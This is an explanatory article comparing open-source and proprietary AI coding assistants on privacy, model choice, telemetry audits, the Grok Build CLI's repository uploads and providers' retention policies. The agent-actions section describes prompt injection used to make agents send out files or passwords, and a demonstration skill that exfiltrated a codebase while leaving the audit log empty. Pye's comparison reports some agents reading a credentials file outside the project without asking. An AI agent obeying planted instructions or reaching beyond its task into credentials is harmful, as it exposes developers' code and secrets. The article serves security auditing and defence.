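# Open-source AI coding assistants compared with proprietary editors: privacy, model choice and control

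## The parts of a coding assistant and which of them can be open

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to help people write software. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and code, and it generates new text in response to its input. The first widely used assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Current assistants also work as agents. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the assistant searches the project, reads and edits files, and runs commands until it has a result.

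Many of these assistants are proprietary, and the companies that sell them keep the source code private. Others are open source, so anyone can read, change and share the code. The choice affects who sees a developer's code, which models the developer can use, and who can change the tool or shut it down. An assistant has several parts, often with different owners, so the choice is seldom between all open and all closed.

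The client is the program on the developer's computer. It may be an editor, an editor extension, or a tool that runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The client contains the harness, which builds each request to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and sends back the results. The model provider is the company or server that receives the requests and runs the model. Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* compares the model to an engine and the harness to the environment that lets the engine do useful work. The model only takes in and produces text, so it can read or change the developer's files only through the harness.

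### One request from start to finish

Suppose a test fails because a function returns "Fizz" for the number 15 instead of "FizzBuzz". (The bug comes from a sample program in *WebSocket mode*, a page in OpenAI's technical documentation.) A developer opens a terminal tool in the project's folder and types "fix this failing test".

The harness adds a lot of text to those four words before it sends anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, lists what the company's terminal tool, Codex CLI, sends, including general instructions for the model, a list of tools it may request, a description of its permissions, any standing instructions the user has saved, and a note of the current folder and the type of terminal. In Bolin's example, the folder's path contains his user name and the name of the project, so the provider receives both before the harness sends any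 code.

The exchange then runs roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends this first request. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for an action: search the project for the name of the test.
2. The harness runs the search on the developer's computer, adds the tool call and its output to the conversation, and sends the conversation back. The model asks for the contents of a file that the search turned up.
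3. The harness reads the file and sends the conversation again, now with the file's text in it. The model asks for an edit to certain lines.
4. The harness writes the change to disk and sends word that it succeeded. The model asks for a run of the test.
5. The harness runs the test and sends the output. The test passes, and the model answers in plain words that the bug is gone. Because this reply contains no tool call, the loop stops and the developer can type again.

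A real repair usually takes longer. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes the same sequence of searching, reading, editing and testing in Codex, and says that fixing a bug takes dozens of requests. In step 3, the provider received the source file because the model requested it, and the developer may never have thought about that file.

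In the basic form of the loop every request carries the entire conversation so far, since the model keeps no memory from one request to the next. The total grows quickly. Let the first request hold *p* tokens (a token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read and providers bill), and let each step add *a* more. Then *n* requests carry

*np* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens altogether. With a first request of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more at each step and 20 requests, the last request is 48,000 tokens long, but by then the harness has sent 580,000. These are round figures for illustration.

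Bolin acknowledges that the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching keeps the computing work closer to proportional to that length, because the provider can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt starts with exactly the same text as the previous one. Changing the list of tools halfway through a task breaks the match. So does switching to another model, which is one small drawback of the freedom to choose models.

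OpenAI has since removed much of the resending. Yu and Nathan report that most of Codex's traffic now goes over a connection that stays open, on which the client sends only the new items while the server keeps the earlier ones in memory. *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement for models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The arrangement saves time (up to about 40 per cent on tasks with 20 or more tool calls, by OpenAI's figures) but makes little difference to what the provider learns, because the server still has the whole conversation each time the model produces an answer.

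Anyone who can read the harness's source can therefore work out what it sends, but not everything the model reads. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server controls Codex's system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt, and that text is not in the client. The server also returns some encrypted items, which the open-source client passes back and forth but its users cannot read. One kind holds the model's reasoning from earlier steps. Another replaces a long conversation after compaction, the step that shortens a conversation before it exceeds the model's maximum length.

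The harness also controls what the model's requests can do to the computer. OpenCode, an open-source terminal tool, has two modes, according to its introduction. One has full access for development work, and the other refuses file edits by default and asks for permission before running a command. Codex runs its command tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach. Bolin warns that this sandbox does not cover tools that users add through MCP servers (small programs that connect an assistant to outside services by a common standard), so those tools must provide their own protection.

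Editors generate a second stream of requests automatically, for the inline suggestions that appear as a programmer types. According to the November instalment of VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), GitHub Copilot first checks whether the new keystrokes follow a suggestion already on the screen, then whether it has a stored suggestion to reuse, and then whether an answer to the previous keystroke is still arriving. It gathers text from the current file, other open files and the wider project and sends a new request only if all three checks fail. Code can therefore leave the computer during ordinary typing, including code from files the programmer isn't working on.

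### Source code, weights and training data

People call a coding assistant "open" for different reasons. The most familiar is that its owners publish the client's source code under a licence. Three licences cover most of the tools discussed here.

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, even inside a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 grants similar freedom but requires a notice on changed files. It also licenses the contributors' patents to users, though anyone who sues claiming that the code infringes a patent loses that licence. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also permits use and change, but anyone who distributes the program or a modified version must make the source available to the recipients under the same licence. A company can modify a tool for its own staff under any of the three licences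 without publishing its changes.

A coding assistant's source code can be public without being open source. Charm publishes the code for Crush, its terminal assistant, under the Functional Source License, which forbids competing commercial use. Each release switches to the MIT license after two years.

None of these licences covers the model that the assistant connects to. A model's closest equivalent to a program file is its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to compute every answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. According to Raschka, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a download of about 22 gigabytes. A person who has the file can keep it indefinitely, run it without a connection and train it further. Weights have their own licences, some of them restrictive. Meta's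 licences for its Llama models, for instance, required very large companies to ask for separate permission.

Model weights are harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read a harness's code and find the line that sends a file to a server, but weights are billions of numbers, so people learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it. Training data can provide some of the missing information, but developers publish it far less often than weights. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with the text used to train them, and the BigCode project released StarCoder2 with the code used to train it. Outsiders can search this data for their own code or for questions from a test used to evaluate the model. Alibaba has published Qwen's weights without its training data, so users can run and modify the model but cannot make those checks.

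### From Copilot to the open terminal tools

GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, introduced Copilot as a preview in June 2021. It completed code inside the editor using an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its present family of coding agents. The extension, the service and the model in the first Copilot were all closed.

Two competitors to Copilot appeared in 2023, one open and one proprietary. Aider, a terminal program that edits files in a developer's local project, was open almost from the start. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates its repository to 9 May 2023, and the file list in a copy of the repository shows that the Apache 2.0 licence was added six days later. The start-up Anysphere built Cursor, a whole editor designed around AI, on the source code of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). It kept its own version proprietary,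 which the code's MIT licence allows. After SpaceX bought it, Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026.

VS Code is only partly open source. Microsoft publishes the source under the MIT licence, but the editor that most people download is Microsoft's own build, which has a separate product licence and additions such as access to Microsoft's extension marketplace. The *Visual Studio Code FAQ* says it is more accurate to call the product "built" on open source than to say that it "is" open source. VSCodium, a volunteer project, compiles the same source without Microsoft's additions, including telemetry, the usage and error data that a program sends to its maker. Anysphere could distribute a closed editor based on Microsoft's code, but a rival could not do the same with the code of Zed, another editor with a built-in agent, because Zed uses version 3 of the GPL.

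Agents took over from completion in 2024 and 2025. Cline, an agent that runs as an editor extension, came out in 2024 and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Anthropic released Claude Code, a closed-source terminal agent, in February 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI that April and published the client's source under Apache 2.0. Users normally sign in with a paid ChatGPT account or an access key to use OpenAI's GPT models, which remain closed.

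The OpenCode repository dates from 30 April 2025 and has the MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms. OpenCode's developers describe it as very similar to Claude Code in capability, but open source and not tied to a provider. It works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or with models on the user's own machine, although the developers recommend the selection they sell.

Meanwhile, Microsoft opened Copilot's client in stages. It released the Copilot Chat extension under the MIT licence on 30 June 2025, and the June instalment of VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) invited readers to inspect the instructions sent to models and the telemetry that Microsoft collects. The code for inline suggestions stayed closed until November. Copilot has been built into the editor since the release of 15 April 2026, described in VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.116* (2026), and a setting turns the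 AI features off. The extension's change log, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code*, is now in the editor's main repository. GitHub's servers and the proprietary models behind them remain closed, so developers can read how Copilot assembles a request but can't check what happens to it afterwards.

As of late 2026, Claude Code, the former Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Meta's Muse Code are proprietary. OpenCode, Cline, Codex CLI, Aider and Zed are open, as are newer or less familiar tools such as goose, OpenHands and Pi. Several makers of open-weight models have also published harnesses, including Alibaba's Qwen Code, Moonshot AI's Kimi Code and DeepSeek Harness. It is harder to say how many people use each tool. OpenCode had about 172,000 GitHub stars in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, but stars count one-click bookmarks rather than users.

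### Four ways to put the parts together

Most users end up with one of four combinations. The table sets out who holds what in each.

| Setup | Example | Who receives the code | Who picks the model | Who can change or stop the client | Who can change or stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed product | The former Cursor with the models its vendor supplies | The vendor, and any outside company whose model it uses | The vendor; users choose from its list | The vendor | The vendor or its model supplier |
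| Open client with a closed model | Codex CLI with a GPT model; OpenCode with Claude | The model provider, and any reseller in between | The user, from what providers sell and the client supports | The project controls official releases; anyone may keep or alter a copy | The model provider |
| Open client with a hosted open-weight model | OpenCode with GLM 5.2 on a hosting company's servers | The hosting company | The user, from what hosts offer | As in the row above | The host controls its own copy; the user can move to another host |
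| Open client with a local model | Qwen Code with Qwen3.6 on the developer's machine | No outside model provider | The user or employer, within the limits of the hardware | As in the row above | The user or employer |

Anyone may keep a copy of an open client, but somebody has to maintain it. The last row of the table applies only if every part is local. Raschka found that Qwen Code can send usage data to Alibaba even with a local model, until the user turns that off. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models at home, also offers cloud models, including GLM 5.2, which is too large for ordinary computers. If a developer selects a cloud model, the code is sent over the internet and the setup belongs one row higher in the table, even though the program on the screen is the same.

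Product names are a poor guide to the setup for other reasons too. Codex can work with a local model because it can send requests to any server that uses the same technical interface as OpenAI's. In the April releases, GitHub (2026) extended "bring your own key" to Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans, which lets customers use an access key they buy directly from a model provider. In its June notes, GitHub (2026) directs people who use Ollama models in the editor to an official extension. Copilot's ordinary subscription has an open client, but GitHub chooses the list of models, so it falls somewhere between the first two rows.

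Even where the software permits every combination of parts, some combinations work better than others. Companies that make both a model and a harness tend to tune one for the other. Raschka cites an Nvidia test in which a Qwen model wrote better code in Qwen Code than in the other harnesses. This is a single result on a small, older model, but it means that a model's score in one client may not carry over to another.

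The table omits one workable combination, a closed client with a local model. Raschka's tutorial covers connecting Claude Code to a Qwen model on the user's own machine, so that prompts go to that model instead of Anthropic's. But users cannot inspect the client's source code, and Raschka notes that Claude Code appears to send data of its own to Anthropic and to the monitoring company Datadog.

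## Checking what leaves the computer

Code, or information about it, can leave a developer's computer by five routes: requests to the model, telemetry, copies of the project that a server indexes or stores, features for sharing work, and the agent's own actions. Free tools can reveal most of this traffic, but the results are easy to misread. The people who ran two of the analyses below had to correct their first conclusions.

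### The five routes

Requests to the model may reach more companies than the user expects. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye recorded the traffic of seven agents between July and September 2025 for Chaser Systems, a company that sells network firewalls. Pye selected a Claude model from Anthropic in Junie, an assistant from the software company JetBrains, but Junie also used a small OpenAI model to summarise its steps, and all the prompts went through JetBrains' servers.

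Several clients use a second, cheaper model for chores such as writing session titles. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request to the main model from 1,886 releases of five terminal agents. They had to filter out earlier requests for a session title from OpenCode and some versions of Claude Code, because those could also contain the user's prompt. According to OpenCode's documentation, as amended in *fix(docs): small_model is not used for summarization*, the program looks for a cheaper model from the user's provider and uses the main one if it finds none. Anyone who sets up a local model for confidential work should also choose the second model explicitly, then check where its requests go.

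Telemetry mostly describes events, such as a prompt, a tool call or an accepted suggestion. In Pye's captures, the events included timestamps, token counts and identifiers for the installation or account. Some of Cursor's events also included file paths, which can reveal something about a project even without its code.

Some clients copy project files to a server, either to index them for searching or to keep a record of the session. Pye recorded Cursor uploading whole source files, even in its Privacy Mode. According to Gergely's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Cursor's indexing processes code on the user's machine and sends only embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what the text means, and the server stores none of the code. The files Pye recorded may have been uploaded for another feature, and the recording can't show whether Cursor kept them. The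 best-documented case is the Grok Build CLI, xAI's terminal tool, which uploaded entire repositories until cereblab (2026) published the evidence in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*.

Users choose to send data when they use a sharing feature, but they may misjudge who can see the result. xAI also uses the name Grok Build for a web service for making small apps, separate from the terminal tool and the renamed editor. In November 2026 the security company Claroc tested 43,551 addresses of apps from that service. Of the 37,571 still online, 35,578 opened without a login, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most were games, calculators and landing pages, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 held private data, including patients' test results and staff passwords. xAI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them. However, when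 Claroc's researchers published from a test account, access for anyone with the link was selected by default.

### Agent actions and local models

With a local model, no outside model provider is involved, but the harness still runs commands on a computer that usually has an internet connection and holds the developer's passwords. For example, publishing a commit sends code to a hosting site. Pye asked each of the seven agents to run the project's tests and upload the report to a public file-sharing site, and all seven could do it, usually after the user approved a command. The harness carries out the upload, so running the model locally does not prevent it.

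In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna found that when Claude Code fetches a web page, the request goes straight from the user's machine to the site, so the site sees the user's IP address. The tool can also reach anything the machine can reach, including internal wikis, development servers and a router's settings page, which Anthropic's servers could not contact directly. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but McCanna points out that people easily click through such prompts in a long session. Claude Code also contacts any connected tools the user has configured as soon as it starts.

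An agent can upload data without the user asking it to. It reads source files, web pages and the output of other programs, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should work on from instructions it should follow. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it can try to make the agent send files or passwords elsewhere. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests this by placing a secret in an isolated environment and checking whether it reaches a mock server. It separately records whether the agent alerted the user. Running the model locally does not remove the risk, because a local model reads the same hostile text and has the same tools.

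Add-ons can cause the same kind of leak. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a February 2026 demonstration in which the security company Mitiga published a "skill" (a package of instructions that an agent loads when needed) in a public catalogue. The skill looked like a testing utility, but after a developer installed and activated it, it sent the project's whole codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty. Li et al. argue that a log of the agent's actions would not be enough anyway, because the agent was following the skill's instructions. Someone checking the log would also need a list of the files the skill should read and the servers it should contact.

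### An audit in five steps

Most of a coding assistant's traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary network recorder shows which servers the computer contacts and how much data it sends them, but not the contents. An intercepting proxy can record the contents. It sits between the client and the internet, decrypts each message, records it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. This works only if the tester has first set the client to trust the proxy's certificate. Pye, McCanna and cereblab all used mitmproxy, a free program.

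An outsider on the network can still learn something from encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used the lengths of tokens in encrypted, streamed answers to reconstruct 27 per cent of the answers and infer the topic of 53 per cent.

The audit needs a throwaway repository and preferably a fresh installation. Employees should get permission first, because many corporate security teams set up alerts for interception tools.

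1. Write down the addresses the assistant should need for the model, sign-in, updates and telemetry. Pye publishes such lists for the seven agents. An address doesn't always reveal the purpose of the traffic, however. Cursor used the same two for prompts, file uploads and telemetry. Uploads can also go to a general cloud-storage address that has no obvious connection with the product.

2. Read the settings and, where the company publishes it, the source. Search for network addresses and for the conditions under which the program contacts them. This can produce false alarms, since a repository also holds build scripts and server code that never run on the user's machine. It can also miss things. Agents assemble their requests at run time, so Paixão and colleagues warn that reading the source alone may not reveal everything that reaches the model.

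3. Plant fake secrets and record the traffic. Each secret should be a unique string, with one in a file the task needs and another in a file it doesn't. Give the agent a trivial task, then a realistic one, and search the recording for the strings. Some parts of an editor may ignore its proxy settings, as Pye discovered, so the network itself should force all traffic through the proxy. A plain search will miss a string inside a compressed archive. And a made-up password may not look enough like a real key to trigger a filter that would have removed one.

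4. Repeat the run with telemetry off, and make the change before the client first starts. When Pye turned off Zed's telemetry during its welcome screens, the editor had time to send one request with identifiers for the computer and installation. Settings can also override one another. A commenter on cereblab's page, wetlink, first reported that two of Grok's privacy settings did nothing, then found that variables left over from the test had overridden them.

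5. Block every address the assistant doesn't need, and check that it still works. McCanna recommends a list of permitted destinations over a list of forbidden ones. Blocking can change the traffic under study: with its telemetry address blocked, Gemini CLI made over a hundred more attempts and tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry. A permitted address can still carry unwanted data, and Cursor's shared addresses make it impossible to block telemetry by address without blocking the assistant too.

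McCanna explains that the recording should isolate one program because Linux captures packets by network connection rather than by program. A general recording therefore mixes the assistant's traffic with all other traffic on the machine. Filtering for the expected server removes the unrelated traffic, but it also hides anything the assistant sends to servers the tester didn't predict. McCanna solves this by giving the assistant its own private network connection.

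A filter that follows only one running process misses traffic from other processes. The researcher cereblab used such a filter and first concluded that Grok's large uploads were failing, because a separate process was making them and sending some directly to Google's addresses. Organisations that monitor employees' computers have a similar problem with agents inside containers or virtual machines, which *Detecting Shadow AI* describes as beyond its detector's reach.

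### The Grok Build CLI uploads

In July 2026 cereblab installed version 0.2.93 of the Grok Build CLI on a Mac, signed in with an ordinary consumer account and recorded its traffic through a proxy. The client sent two separate streams, one carrying the conversation with the model and the other uploading an archive to storage. When the agent read a file of fake passwords, the contents went out unaltered in the first stream, and a copy went into the archive. Any cloud assistant has to send the files its model reads, although it could remove obvious passwords first.

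The other stream, to storage, did not depend on what the model read. In one session cereblab used a 12 GB repository of random files. The requests to the model came to 196,705 bytes, or about 192 KB. Meanwhile the client sent 5.10 GiB to storage in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and the server accepted all of them. The ratio is

5,476,083,317 / 196,705 ≈ 27,800.

The model exchanged only 192 KB, so it could not have read gigabytes of files. The researcher stopped recording before the upload finished, when the client had sent data equal to a little under half the repository's size.

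A smaller test matters more because it identified the contents of an upload, which the volume alone can't do. In a real project, cereblab planted a file with a unique marker and told the agent to reply "OK" without reading or opening any files. The client still uploaded a git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. cereblab unpacked the captured bundle and recovered the planted file, marker included, and all four earlier commits. The same test worked on a second, unrelated project.

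Before that test, cereblab had turned off "Improve the model", the privacy setting a user would be most likely to try. This did not affect the upload, because the setting controlled training and the server still signalled to the client that uploads were on.

Other users found signs of the same behaviour. wetlink's log listed 339 project snapshots queued for upload, and one session covered wetlink's entire home directory. Two more users told The Stack that their logs showed signs of uploads from private repositories (*Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*).

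The uploads stopped on 13 July without an update to the client. The Hacker News reported that cereblab retested the same version six times and saw no uploads, and that the server's reply now contained an instruction to disable them. xAI, by then part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, said it had never stored code for business customers with zero data retention, a contractual promise not to keep requests. It directed consumers to a `/privacy` command, but cereblab tested the command and found that it changed how long the company kept data and did not stop the client from sending it.

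Elon Musk wrote that retaining some data helped with debugging, and promised that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company has not explained why debugging needed whole repositories. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists other open questions, including how many users the uploads affected, whether anyone had looked at the data, and how customers could verify its deletion. Developers who had run the tool still needed to replace any passwords in their repositories, including those they had deleted from the current files, because the bundles contained the old versions.

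On 15 July the company published the client's source under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code in a single commit, so outsiders could not follow its development. Some upload code remained, but the function for uploading a session now returned a fixed error. The company said it had always respected a user's choice to disable uploads. This may be true for users who did so through a line in the client's configuration file, which wetlink found did block whole-repository uploads, but not for those who turned off "Improve the model" expecting that to stop uploads.

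A compiled release was less reassuring than the published source code. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which found that the program still contained the upload code and that only a server-side setting disabled it. xAI could therefore have resumed uploads from that version without users installing anything.

The recordings establish that code left the machine and that xAI's server accepted it, but they are not evidence that xAI trained models on the code or that employees read it. In addition, cereblab did not test whether the client uploaded files that git was configured to ignore, try every account type and setting, or search all of xAI's documentation for a disclosure.

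### Seven agents compared

Pye's study for Chaser Systems is older, but it covers more tools and a longer task. Each agent started with a small Flappy Bird game in Python. It had to explore the project, suggest code as Pye typed, add a leaderboard that stored scores in a database, then commit the work and upload the test report. Finally, Pye asked about the machine's Amazon cloud account and told the agent to list the contents of the credentials file, which was outside the project. Where possible, Pye ran the tasks with telemetry off, on, and on but with its addresses blocked.

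| Agent | Telemetry on | Telemetry off | Request for the credentials file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junie | 6 batches in 30 minutes | None noted | Read it after approval |
| Gemini CLI | 8 requests | None noted | Refused |
| Codex CLI | No separate telemetry seen | No setting found | Read it without asking |
| Claude Code | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB | None noted | Usually read it after approval |
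| Zed | About 5 requests | One request if turned off during set-up | Read it without asking, then warned |
| Copilot in VS Code | About 260 requests | Still contacted three telemetry addresses | Refused |
| Cursor | Many kinds, to four addresses | No setting found; Privacy Mode made no visible difference | Read it after approval |

Pye blocked the telemetry addresses for five agents, and all five kept working. The results do not divide neatly between open and closed clients. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Zed were all open, yet Gemini CLI and Zed sent telemetry by default, and Codex, running in a mode that needs few approvals, read the credentials without asking. Zed's autocomplete also sent the current file and recent changes from other files every few characters.

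Zed's *Privacy and Security* promises that people can use the editor without sharing any data with the company. That promise is consistent with Pye's results only if the user changes the settings before starting the editor.

Some of the differences may come from the models, because Pye used Claude Sonnet 4 where possible but Gemini CLI, Codex and Copilot ran other models. Copilot still refused to read the credentials after Pye switched it to an older Claude model, which suggests that the refusal came from Copilot's own instructions or controls. Chaser Systems has a commercial interest, since its firewall blocks addresses like these, but Pye describes the set-up and tasks in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

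The figures are also dated. In October 2026, The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* reported nine runs with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The tools sent none of the planted markers and no repository bundle. Codex did send about 400 KB of usage metrics, whereas Pye had found no separate telemetry a year earlier. The site is largely machine-run, and it tested a single prompt on one computer, so the result is useful mainly as a check for uploads like Grok's.

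### OpenCode's connections

*OpenCode Network Connections* (voodisss, 2026) reviews the source code of OpenCode 1.3.0 and lists five addresses belonging to the project or its services. That version contacted two of them without the user asking, one to check for updates and the other, models.dev, to download a list of available models at start-up and every hour after that. It contacted the others only for session sharing, a GitHub command and an experimental browser interface.

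Users can turn off update checks, requests for the model list and sharing with the settings `OPENCODE_DISABLE_AUTOUPDATE`, `OPENCODE_DISABLE_MODELS_FETCH` and `OPENCODE_DISABLE_SHARE`. One user complained that the program could still request the model list before it checked the setting. The browser interface loaded its pages from OpenCode's server, and users had no setting to prevent this. It therefore failed on networks without internet access, and one user reported that it also revealed project paths. It did not send prompts to that server. Web search through an outside company, Exa, was off by default but turned on automatically for customers of OpenCode Zen, the project's model service.

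On 25 March 2026 voodisss published corrections to the first version of the review, which had wrongly stated that OpenCode had no privacy policy and had presented optional features as if the project had concealed them. It also reported that the client contained two analytics services, PostHog and Honeycomb. Both names appear in the repository, but one is in a script the developers run when building the program and the other is in the code for their website's dashboard. Recording the client's traffic would probably have exposed this mistake, because neither service would have appeared in the recording.

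The review omits requests to the model provider, which are the main way code leaves OpenCode in most set-ups. It is also dated, since OpenCode has passed version 2.3.2. Someone auditing the current version can still begin the first step with the list.

### What source code adds to a recording

A recording shows only what a client did during the test. Source code can show what it would do in other circumstances, such as when a user runs a rarely used command or a server changes a setting. If Grok's source had been public in June, a reader could have found the upload code without recording an upload. But it is uncertain whether anyone would have looked, because the program has more than 800,000 lines. Recording a few runs can be a quicker way to find a large upload, and the source can then help explain what triggered it.

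Neither a recording of the traffic nor the client's source code shows what happens to data after it reaches the server, including whether the provider stores it, trains on it or deletes it as promised. For example, nobody outside xAI could confirm the deletion that Musk announced.

Published source code may also differ from the program that people install. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the company periodically copies code from its internal repository to the public Grok repository. A file records which internal version each copy came from, but outsiders can't see that version. The Stochastic Parrot searched one version of the public code for `disable_codebase_upload`, the switch that stopped the July uploads, and found no match. The company may have removed the switch, in which case the public code doesn't show how the earlier program worked.

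A user can close this gap by running a client they compiled from source they have examined. Automatic updates have to stay off, or the program may replace itself with an unchecked version. Compiling can take some work. Gergely reports that the tests in Grok's first public release failed to compile, with more than 190 errors. The traffic audit is still worth running on the compiled program, since the user may have missed something in the source.

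## Reading what providers may do with the code they receive

Once code reaches a provider's server, the developer depends on the promises in the provider's contracts and policies. Even when a provider calls its service "private", as providers often do, a developer needs separate answers to four questions: whether the provider stores the code after answering, how long it keeps it, who can read it, and whether it trains models on it.

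A provider may protect code in one way but not in others. Anthropic does not train on business customers' code without permission, but by default it stores that code for 30 days, during which an attacker could steal it or a court could demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that software that scans for misuse has to read the text even if no employee can.

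### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep requests and answers once it has responded, usually requires a business account and the provider's approval. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, the company turns it on separately for each organisation, so a firm that sets up a second organisation has to ask again.

The promise usually has an exception for suspected abuse. Anthropic may keep data connected with policy violations even when a customer has zero data retention.

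Courts can also override a provider's deletion schedule, and a policy of not storing data protects users from this risk much better than a promise to delete it later. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some users had already erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

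Some features must store data to work. If a customer uploads a document through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic keeps it until the customer deletes it, regardless of the retention agreement. Anthropic's structured-output feature, which makes answers follow a fixed format, stores some data for up to 24 hours. The agreement also excludes beta products unless the customer negotiates otherwise.

Since June 2026, how long a provider keeps code has also depended on the choice of model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models for which the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied even to businesses that already had zero data retention, and it covers access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that attackers can spread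 their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it would miss them.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on those terms, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic has since begun a scheme that lets customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends any warnings to the customer. While the scheme rolls out, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention for internal work, but Anthropic may withdraw that option.

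OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2026 that it could offer approved businesses its most advanced models without retaining their data, and it was testing a system that would send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the DeepLearning.AI article appeared.

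Users cannot get around such rules with an open client. If an organisation with zero data retention isn't allowed to use a Fable model, Anthropic's server rejects the request no matter how the user has configured the client.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

On 25 March 2026 GitHub announced that it would train AI models on data from individual Copilot users. The change took effect on 24 April and covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. Training is on by default, and users have to turn it off themselves in their privacy settings. Anyone who had already opted out through GitHub's earlier data-collection setting remains opted out.

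GitHub calls the material "interaction data". It includes:

- prompts, and the code snippets that the model receives with them
- suggestions that the user accepts or edits
- code around the cursor, comments and documentation
- file names, the structure of the repository and the user's movements through it
- use of features such as chat, and ratings of suggestions

GitHub excludes data from Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and enterprise-owned repositories from training. It also excludes issues, discussions and private repositories "at rest", a phrase it says it chose deliberately. GitHub does not train on the stored copy of a private repository, but when a developer uses Copilot there, the harness includes parts of the repository's files in requests, which count as interaction data. A long session can therefore make much of a private project available for training.

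Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who don't opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates (companies in its corporate family, including Microsoft) a licence to use the data to develop and train AI models. GitHub says an opt-out also binds its affiliates, and that it will not give the data to outside model providers for their own training. Opting out stops only future collection. When asked how long it keeps the data, GitHub said the period varies and can be up to five years.

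GitHub justified the policy by saying that it matches industry practice and that training on data from Microsoft employees had already improved its models, with programmers accepting more suggestions in several languages. It published no figures for the improvement, so outsiders cannot judge how much the data improves Copilot.

The default is awkward for employers, who can't easily see how staff or contractors have set their personal accounts. Washington State University responded by approving only the Copilot licences it manages. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires anyone who wants to use a personal plan on university code to turn training off and get written approval first.

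### Cursor before and after its sale

The editor Cursor, now Grok Build, has a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor promised in the 9 June 2026 version of its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, before the sale to SpaceX, that it would not train on customer data with the setting on. Cursor also had zero-retention agreements with its model providers. These did not cover models that Cursor labelled as exceptions or that an administrator had to enable. Cursor and the providers could still store conversations that set off an abuse detector. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor could store code, prompts and editing actions and train on them.

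On the same page, Cursor acknowledged that it temporarily holds encrypted file contents on its servers to save time, which helps explain why Pye's recordings showed it uploading whole source files in Privacy Mode. Cursor also said that indexing uploads the codebase in small pieces, which contradicts Gergely's account that only embeddings leave the machine. Cursor discards the readable code after each indexing request but may keep the embeddings, file names and other metadata.

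A revision of 15 July referred users to SpaceXAI's retention policies as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It removed the names of three companies that run models for Cursor, so the page no longer showed which companies might hold users' code. The revision also deleted a footnote that had exempted accounts from before 15 October 2025 from some sharing with model providers. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives policies, rated the revision low in severity despite these removals.

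Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Cursor wird Grok Build* that SpaceX has owned Cursor since August. The main Privacy Mode promises remained in the version of 3 September, after the sale, which ConductAtlas also captured. In late November, Cursor's *Privacy Policy* still named Anysphere as the responsible company, but it let Anysphere share personal data with any company that controls it, which now means SpaceX. Customers who remember the Grok Build CLI's uploads may want to know which company their contract is with. Cornelißen notes that the announcement of the new name did not say whether contracts would change, and advises teams to check.

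### Personal and business accounts

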